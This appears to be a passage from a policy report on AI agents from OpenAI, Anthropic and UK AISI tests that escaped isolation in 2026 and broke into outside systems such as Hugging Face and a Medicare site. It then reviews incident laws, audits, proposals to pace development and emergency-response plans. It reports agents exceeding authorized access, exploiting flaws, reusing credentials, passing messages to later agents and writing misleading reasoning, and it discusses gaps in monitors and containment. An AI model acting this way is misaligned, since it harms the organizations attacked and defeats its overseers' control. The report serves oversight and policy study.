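| OpenAI, Medicare website, June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12, in a review of old runs | No known intervention during the breach | Services Australia on September 10; the public on September 24 | Government taskforce and rapid review; AI safety law planned for 2027 |
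| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI made the link on July 20 | Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials; OpenAI began shutting down the tests on July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20; the public on July 21 | Test disabled, main model shut down, network access restricted |
| Anthropic, four cases, from January | Anthropic, on July 24 and in August, in reviews of old runs | PyPI removed the package; one model stopped by itself | Affected organizations from July 27; the public on July 30 and in September | Live monitoring, stronger isolation, requirements for testing partners |
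| UK AISI, July 25–28 | AISI's security team, on July 28 | The maintainer refused the code; AISI ended all runs within an hour of the alert | GitHub before publication; the public on August 4 | Tighter internet controls, monitoring during tests |

Only AISI's case went from a live alert to full containment within a day. Outsiders were the first to notice two of OpenAI's cases. The Medicare breach and all four Anthropic cases turned up in old records, and by the time the operator knew about them, it was effectively too late for containment.

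Meta and Google have confirmed cases too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Meta's August statement about a misconfigured outside test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and a September report that a Google model gained unauthorized access to three outside systems.

### Behavior, built-in protection and outside response

Each case began with a failure of model behavior, in which an agent pursued something its task did not justify. The limits were clearer in some cases than in others. None of the prompts in Anthropic's cases defined which systems were in scope. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when replays added signs that it had no authorization, so clearer instructions might have been enough for that model. Mythos 5, however, carried on in situations where it could identify the harm when asked directly.

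Isolating an AI test from the internet is meant to contain failures, as a compartment does in a tower. Anthropic's isolation had a gap that nobody had checked for and that an inspection would have found. OpenAI's agents broke out by using flaws that the company had not known about, so OpenAI needed a second barrier that did not depend on the first. AISI had left internet access open and could have closed it at any time.

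Agents also need to be kept separate from each other. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and tools through an internal server, and in AISI's test one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. An agent can therefore use what an earlier one left behind, even after staff have ended the earlier run.

Automatic monitoring, the counterpart of sprinklers in a tall building, has had gaps at several organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out changes on August 31, and the company reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its own cases. However, it tested them on incidents it already knew about, which are easier to catch than new ones.

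The software maintainer and PyPI both responded well without any warning from the operator, but two of the organizations that Claude attacked never noticed. Even alert outsiders could protect only their own systems. The wiki moderator could delete pages and Hugging Face could replace its passwords, but neither could switch off an agent running on OpenAI's machines. Victims and operators therefore need to contact each other promptly, though the moderator would first have had to find out whose agents they were.

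### Who investigated, and with what powers

Every operator investigated its own accident first. AISI is part of a government department and doesn't sell models, but it was still examining its own decisions. It exchanged findings with Anthropic, whose model was involved, and both published their reports on October 23. AISI is also giving METR access for an independent review.

OpenAI's lawyers retained the security firm CrowdStrike, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine the agents' behavior and publish their own report. Anthropic's agreement with METR runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. This access is generous, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily.

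New York's factory commissioners could compel testimony under oath, but none of OpenAI's outside reviewers could have made its on-call staff explain the June 27 decision that way. Hong Kong's fire committee could not compel testimony either, but it did hear people with grievances against the authorities. The reports on the AI cases come almost entirely from the operators and from specialists they let in.

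Australia has come closest to a public inquiry. Its taskforce is to examine whether the breach broke the law and whether existing laws are adequate. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that criminal charges are possible. The emails showing the government's delays became public because Senator Fatima Payman requested them. They show much less about what OpenAI's staff did between August 12 and September 10.

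The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) mentions an investigation by the state of Alabama, but the entry is an AI-generated summary and is weak evidence on its own. The European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

People who investigate AI incidents have better records than fire investigators. They can read every command an agent gave and much of the reasoning it wrote down, whereas the Triangle inquiry relied largely on witnesses' memories. But written reasoning can mislead, as Anthropic discovered when it took its models' statements at face value in July.

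### How far to trust the companies' explanations

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The word "rare" is hard to accept because, according to the company's own timeline, its agents had tried to get around their limits in May, June and July.

The impossible tasks are a better explanation, but only a partial one. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI also saw unauthorized actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so correcting the tasks would not have prevented them all.

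Both companies argue that the versions customers use are safer. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during its security test more than 100-fold. Anthropic says the filters on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked its three main cases. These measurements are useful, but the companies made them on their own products after the incidents.

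Anthropic also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. OpenAI's cases are evidence against this for agents in general. Neither the agent that entered the Medicare website nor the one that attacked the internal server on May 8 had a hacking task. The first was researching health spending, and the second had a spreadsheet to complete. However, the Medicare agent lacked the usual public safeguards, so its case is stronger evidence about the agents companies run internally than about those they sell.

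The September revision makes Anthropic's account more believable, since a company gains little by admitting that its first explanation was too favorable to its product. But the admission also partly serves Anthropic's interests, because the company cites the cases as a reason to slow frontier AI development, a policy it already supported.

All the operators report limited harm, and the known losses support this. Those losses include copied and deleted records, four private code repositories and some unpublished statistics. AISI found no real-world harm from its test.

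The limited damage in these cases is weak evidence that containment works. The agents were only trying to get a flag, a file or the answers to a test, and several had the access to do much more damage than they did. AISI judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several instances and depended on human vigilance.

### The cases nobody has disclosed

The published figures are not enough to calculate a general rate of break-ins. Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI gave every agent a hard task and an open connection, while Anthropic's total covers many models and kinds of test. In most of Anthropic's runs, the agent may never have had an opportunity to break in.

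By the end of September, OpenAI had published notices on three incidents and nine further reports of misaligned behavior, according to Järviniemi and colleagues' list. Those numbers partly reflect how hard the company looked. Organizations that search their records find more cases, so ranking developers by disclosed incidents would reward the ones that kept poor records or never checked them.

Anthropic's second search found the four known cases again and no others as serious, which is mild evidence that few more remain in its files. But Claude did much of the reading, so the search could have missed cases that Claude tends to misread. Outsiders occasionally provide a check, as in September, when the research group Transluce reported finding early agent activity, including hacking attempts, on a public website.

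A break-in stays hidden if the victim doesn't notice it and the operator doesn't look for it. Two of the organizations that Claude attacked noticed nothing for up to three months. They learned of the break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search.

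## AI laws and proposals to slow development

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to warn an organization whose systems its agent has entered. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents to a state agency, but only those that meet a narrow definition. The European Union's AI Act has broader language and far larger fines, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test.

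### What three American states require

The three state laws are close copies of one another. California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains one. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same two thresholds.

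A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company identifies and responds to serious incidents and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company must also send the state summaries of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments.

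The states let each company choose its own safeguards. It is as if a city required a tower's owner to write and follow a fire plan but did not require sprinklers. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which gives it a reason to promise little. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
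|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
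| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller companies that train a model above 10^26 operations must also report incidents, but the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

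New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and she signed amendments the following March, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The amendments cut one maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the other from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to $300 million.

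### Which incidents count

The states define a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require serious harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
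- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-ins of 2026 were probably not reportable under these definitions. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth definition arguably applies, because OpenAI's agents had been getting around their network limits for weeks in tests meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But using a flaw in a server is not obviously a deceptive technique.

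State laws differ in when the reporting deadline starts to run, as well as in its length. California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which can start once the developer has facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A company whose staff misread a clear alert might therefore still be late in those two states. OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach, about twice California's limit and nearly ten times New York's.

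The public will learn little from the reports. All three states exempt them from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized totals. California's first summary is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Until a state publishes its summary, outsiders cannot tell from its official figures whether companies have reported anything.

### The EU's first enforcement cases

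The AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models on the European market. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Ordering a withdrawal is the closest these laws come to closing a dangerous building, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

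The Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. In October its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's break-ins after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Euronews reporting. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

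The legal dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. A company could argue that its agents were in an internal security test, so the Act does not apply. But the people Bloomberg spoke to suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

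The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against applying the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents acted on real networks. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face. The exemption also applies only before a model goes on the market, so it should protect a company less if the model was already on sale. Timing is also a problem for the Commission, because OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines.

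A broad reading of the exemption would exclude the situations in which the known failures have happened, much as building codes leave a gap for towers under renovation. The American state laws handle this part better because they expressly require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, although they define an incident very narrowly.

### What 10^26 operations measures

For a standard language model, a common approximation is

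training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

where a token is a short piece of text, on average a bit less than a word. A model with a trillion weights reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would need nearly 8,000 years for this at a realistic speed, and 32,000 of them would need about three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $140 million. This is close to a second threshold in New York's original bill, which according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* covered models that also cost more than $100 million in computing.

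The states count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot keep training out of the count by doing it after that run.

Training computation is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But better methods produce the same capability with fewer operations. Many recent models, for example, use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula. If a model uses a tenth of its weights, the same 17 trillion tokens take about 10^25 operations.

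Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though computing power still matters a great deal.

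A developer counts as a frontier developer if even one of its models is above the compute threshold, so Anthropic stays covered by the law when it releases weaker or cheaper models. Other duties depend on the individual model. The developer must publish a transparency report only for a new frontier model, and must report incidents only if they involve one. California encourages reports on other models but does not require them. If a Claude model had led the field in 2026 with 9 × 10^25 operations, Anthropic would not have had to publish a transparency report for it or report incidents involving it. A new rival that reached the frontier without ever training a model above the threshold would have no duties under these laws.

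New York made a similar mistake with buildings when it required fire-resistant interiors only above 150 feet, which left out the 135-foot building where the Triangle workers died. In both cases lawmakers chose a number that was easy to apply but only roughly matched the danger. The building rule's error stayed the same, because a 135-foot loft was as far beyond the ladders in 1911 as when it opened, but the AI threshold becomes less accurate as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, then after about two years a developer could use only 10^25 operations to match a model that once took 10^26.

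The EU set its threshold at 10^25, which gives it roughly two more years by the same arithmetic. The threshold is also only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it if the model is capable enough, and a company can argue that a model above it is not capable enough. This is more flexible than a strict definition, but it requires officials who can judge capability.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are above the computation threshold. Kaplan says public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator who relied on those estimates could wrongly believe that the law covered some models.

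### Five hundred million dollars

Revenue is easier to check than computation, but it is a weaker indicator of danger. It mainly identifies companies that can afford lawyers and compliance staff. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue yet could train the world's most capable model and avoid both the framework duty and the fines.

The laws also do not cover someone who downloads a powerful model, removes its safeguards and runs it. California and New York define a frontier developer by how much computation the developer has used or intends to use, and removing safeguards takes very little.

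California's legislators recognized some of this when they wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation might be needed. They also required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. A capability test would track danger better than the threshold of 10^26 operations, but developers would find out later whether they were covered, and outsiders would have a harder time checking. One solution would be to keep the computation threshold and add a capability test below it, as the EU does. The department can only recommend a change, so the legislature would have to pass it.

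### Independent audits and the three dates

Independent audits of AI companies can reveal whether a promised safeguard is operating, though they do not contain failures themselves. They are similar to a building inspection that finds a closed sprinkler valve before a fire.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. The senate voted 52 to 5 for the bill and the house 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and examines the developer's internal controls.

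Two details limit what an audit can reveal. The auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, so a company that follows a weak framework can pass. The company also publishes the report with redactions, and the state receives the redacted copy, so the official responsible for enforcement may not learn about a safeguard failure that the auditor found.

For audits, the first of the three dates is about 2025, when AI agents came into common use. The second, when a working audit first existed, is harder to pin down. METR's reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI show that some outside experts can already do this kind of work, but none of those reviews was a full check of whether a company had followed its framework.

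California's legislators were less optimistic than Illinois's about how soon auditors would be ready. A 2025 draft of SB 53 required audits but delayed them until 2030, to give what a California State Assembly committee called the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped the requirement. New York's legislators had also removed an audit requirement from an early version of the RAISE bill. The Triangle commissioners gave a reason similar to California's for not requiring fire alarms. Such delays can prolong themselves, because few people will train as auditors until a law creates customers for them. Illinois set a date, which gave auditors about 18 months to prepare.

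The third date, when most of the relevant companies have had an audit, cannot come before 2028 unless they volunteer for audits earlier. A 2028 date would make the lag about three years, which is very short by the standards of tall buildings. But at METR's latest pace, AI time horizons would grow 32-fold between the signing of the Illinois law and the day its audit duty begins. The date could be much later if most *models* in use must be audited, because the law does not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations or people who run downloaded models.

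A bipartisan draft of a federal law would have the government license organizations to audit the largest AI developers, and a Virginia law orders a study of such a system (DLA Piper, 2026).

### Proposals to limit the speed of development

The laws in force set duties for developers but do not limit how capable a model may be. They resemble Washington's rule that buildings above 75 feet had to be fireproof. The measures closest to the city's height caps are still proposals, and most would limit the speed of development rather than capability.

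In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Regulators usually try to shorten the lag between capability and protection by speeding up protection, but Amodei also wants to slow capability growth.

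Amodei gave the details at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government would also gain the power to block risky training.

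The speed limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger new model is allowed to help build its successor. It is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one and the steps come faster and faster. With a wait of *W* days, at most 365 ÷ *W* generations a year can build on one another, however fast the work goes. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 60-day wait allows six.

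According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The wait alone would allow 26 generations a year. If a new generation now takes four months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12 percent, compared with 50 percent for 60 days and 75 percent for 90. The effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait. Parekh also reports that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, which probably slows it more for now than the 14-day wait does.

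A legally required wait would also need a threshold. Someone would have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one, and a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements that each fall just short. The same problem is more serious for the power to block training. China's rule that officials must consult the fire service about tall towers is similarly vague.

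### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing an established company of asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. The charge seems plausible, because Anthropic already employs people who write risk assessments and work with outside evaluators, while a newer company would have to hire such people. A delay in development could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins.

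Amodei anticipated the charge in September, writing that Anthropic had long supported regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture. That shows consistency but does not address who benefits. A better reply is that a law that applied only to frontier companies would impose costs mainly on the leaders, and a rival far behind the frontier would have time to catch up. This depends on where legislators set the threshold. Sacks would have a much stronger case if every company needed embedded evaluators.

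Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The rise is only weak evidence, because investors may have expected the rules to protect the company or may have been relieved that its own wait was so short.

An interested party can still be right, as Chicago's real estate board may have been when it asked for a height limit. But its motive is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, especially the exemptions.

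### Losing ground to China

The other main objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones did not. Amodei shares part of this concern. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and warns against letting authoritarian states build AI first. The November plan is a compromise meant to slow development by less than the American lead.

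The gap of 3 to 12 months between downloadable and closed models is a rough guide to the size of that lead, since many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. If American companies produced two much stronger generations a year and stopped all other progress during each wait, they would lose four to six months a year. A 12-month lead would be gone in two to three years, and a three-month lead in less than one. This is a worst case, because work would not really stop, but it shows that repeated waits could use up the lead.

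Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan slows development too little, whereas Sacks objects that it regulates too much. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

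Lifland's plan depends on China agreeing to it and on each country being able to verify that the other has slowed down. If public estimates of training computation are unreliable even for an American company, checking a foreign rival's computation would be harder still. This difficulty is an argument for the tools the employees' letter asked for, whichever policy governments choose.

How much a wait of two or three months would help depends on what developers need to fix. Anthropic announced new monitoring and stronger isolation for its tests 38 days after it found its first three break-ins, so a 60-day wait could cover repairs of that kind. It would also just cover the 54 days OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach in its records. But Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, months after a 90-day wait would have ended.

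## Emergency plans and response capacity for AI failures

No single organization does for AI failures what a fire department does for fires. A fire department has a number anyone can call, its own equipment and the legal power to enter a burning building. The first person to notice a serious AI failure might have neither the equipment nor the authority to respond, because the company running the model would have most of the equipment and the government would have most of the authority.

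### Who would respond

If a model runs on its developer's machines, the developer's on-call staff can stop it and cancel its access. If an agent has moved to rented computers, the company that rents them out has to cut it off. National cyber agencies warn possible victims and help them repair their systems, but they generally cannot switch off a model in a private data center. Meanwhile, the owners of the systems under attack have to protect themselves.

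In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, examined Britain's readiness for AI security incidents. It concluded that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*) and that safeguards rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. The Centre proposed emergency powers.

American proposals have focused on planning and early warning. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the federal government, borrows from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. Apollo Research (2025), an AI safety organization, suggested that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate containment across departments where necessary. Current state laws impose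 narrower reporting duties. The Future Society, a nonprofit, is working with federal and state officials to test how existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis.

A company's staff need to know in advance who may stop an AI system. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), written for In-Q-Tel, an investor that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment. An organization's policy should also name who makes decisions during an incident and give guidance on when to watch a suspicious system and when to stop it. OpenAI's responders faced that choice on June 27, 2026, and let their agents continue. A written rule could have required them to justify the decision to someone more senior, though it might not have changed their minds.

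### Three classes of containment

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher proposed a framework with the most explicit scale of responses. It covers only incidents in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly or impossible, so the break-ins that summer were probably too small to qualify. The responses depend on how severe the incident is and whether the AI is working against the people trying to stop it.

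| Class | Scale of the response | If the AI is an adversary | If the failure is an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdown orders, national network divisions |
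| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and industrial production | Shutdowns in several countries at once |

A company can carry out Class 0 measures by itself. Class 1 measures need a government, and they could interrupt supply chains that depend on digital networks. Class 2 measures could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher reserves them for cases in which humanity is about to lose control permanently. Automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 because a false alarm would be catastrophic.

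The step from Class 0 to Class 1 would probably be abrupt. An AI system that has spread beyond one data center is likely to be running as many copies or cooperating agents, so closing a second or third data center would rarely be enough. Officials might have to go from handling a local problem to ordering a national shutdown in one decision, whereas fire commanders can often watch a fire climb and call for more crews.

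Class 1 measures also work only on machines that the authorities can find and control, which would not include consumer devices with hidden copies.

The framework leaves out how to detect an incident and verify that it is real. This is a serious omission because responders have to know whether they face an accident or an adversary before they can choose a column in the table. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this and adds that the framework needs much more work before anyone could use it.

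### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Gruetzemacher suggests setting the threshold for each class at roughly the damage that its measures would cause. Read literally, this would make officials wait until an incident had done as much harm as a shutdown would, and society would then suffer both. It makes more sense to compare the cost of a shutdown with the further damage it could prevent. A shutdown is worth ordering if

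*p* × *s* × *L* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *s* the chance that the shutdown stops it, *L* the further damage if nobody acts, and *D* the damage from the shutdown itself.

Suppose an incident would do another $500 billion of damage, and a network shutdown would cost $50 billion and have an even chance of stopping it. Officials should order the shutdown if they are more than 20 percent sure that the threat is real. If hospitals, banks and food distributors had backups that reduced the cost of a shutdown to $10 billion, the threshold would fall to 4 percent. Good backups would therefore let officials act on weaker evidence, which usually means acting sooner.

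The other half of Gruetzemacher's case for resilience is making sure people can always regain control, however capable the AI is. Robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly renew a cryptographic permission built into the hardware. Power plants could keep a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass over a network. Both protections are built in and would work without anyone having to outthink the AI.

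Gruetzemacher argues that such work can start at once because, unlike a pause in AI development, it is politically feasible. That may be true of starting, but fitting new controls to a country's power plants and robots would be an enormous retrofit, and most New York offices missed a 15-year deadline to install sprinklers. Gruetzemacher also says it is unclear which organizations could manage the effort, and that no state has acted on existing research into how to feed people after infrastructure collapses.

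Resilience could be worthwhile even if no AI ever escapes control. For example, a backup that lets a hospital survive a deliberate network shutdown also helps in an ordinary ransomware attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become persistent in economies that use AI agents, and treats the ability to withstand them as part of a competitive national strategy.

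### Emergency plans in 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI as of August 31, 2026. They worked for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, and used public documents. For emergency response, they asked whether a country

- has an emergency plan that covers AI
- has explicit arrangements for agencies to work together
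- has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024
- has handled a real AI incident since 2024
- has reviewed an incident or made improvements afterward
- has records of restoring a system or checking that repairs worked

They then placed each country in one of five tiers and counted the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". A country in the second-highest tier needs a plan, either an exercise or a real incident, and at least one of the coordination, review and recovery items.

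| Capacity | Countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | Around 40 percent |
| Sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30 percent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Around one-quarter |
| Limiting permissions and controlling deployment | About one-fifth |

About ten of the 24 countries had reasonably complete arrangements for emergencies, and about 16 had them for monitoring. High-income countries were generally better prepared, but Qiao and colleagues gave no overall scores and warned against treating the results as a ranking.

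The criteria measure whether a country has arrangements more than how well it uses them. A country can reach even the top tier for emergency response without ever holding an exercise, as long as it has handled a real incident and reviewed it. The criteria also don't measure speed, so an agency that took nine days to pass a warning to the prime minister's office, as happened in Australia, could satisfy all six.

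The assessment may be too harsh in other ways. It did not count general cybersecurity plans unless they mentioned AI, although a cyber agency would probably use them against an AI agent too. Some emergency plans are also secret, and the assessment notes that a lack of public evidence does not prove that a country has no plan.

### China's four phases

China has gone further than most countries in including AI in its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs of them, responding and rebuilding.

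In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee applied these phases to companies that offer generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Most Chinese rules so far have dealt more with illegal content and ordinary security breaches than with catastrophes.

Zhang and colleagues propose linking the emergency system to capability thresholds. Regulators would require each leading developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and to decide beforehand which safeguards each level of ability requires. When a model approached a threshold, stronger protections would take effect and the authorities would have time to prepare. The thresholds would help only if the test results were reliable and the government could see them. A survey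 that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

The proposal gives detail mainly on the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues write that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. For the response phase, they suggest that developers suspend access to a dangerous model and that computing companies cut off the hardware it runs on. Neither measure would stop a model whose weights the public had already downloaded, so for China's many downloadable models the thresholds would have to apply before release.

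China had a small real test of its response capacity in early 2026, when technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber response team warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. Their authority over those organizations made this possible, but they had no comparable way to remove the software from every private computer.

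### RAND's rogue-agent exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organization RAND, gives an unusually detailed account of an exercise on AI out of control. The same scenario was run four times, for two hours each, over two months from the spring of 2025. Participants played senior officials advising the US president. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the other 33.

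The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

The participants' advice depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan, but if an AI agent was acting by itself, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both at once. Participants found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

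OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in a week after the intrusion ended, about the same delay as in RAND's scenario. But OpenAI had the agents' records. If the operator had been unknown or had stayed silent, Hugging Face might have needed much longer to attribute the attack.

Participants in every run also wanted to shut down selected machines, but doubted that the government could do it. They lacked a list of the most vulnerable systems and a quick way to work with the companies that owned them. Some worried that the agents would have compromised ordinary communications. In two runs, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy infected machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

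All four groups wanted a channel to China prepared in advance. Chatham House, a British policy institute, similarly argues for drafting agreements before a crisis, because leaders will have too little time to negotiate from scratch. Such an agreement could at least settle whom to call and what evidence to share.

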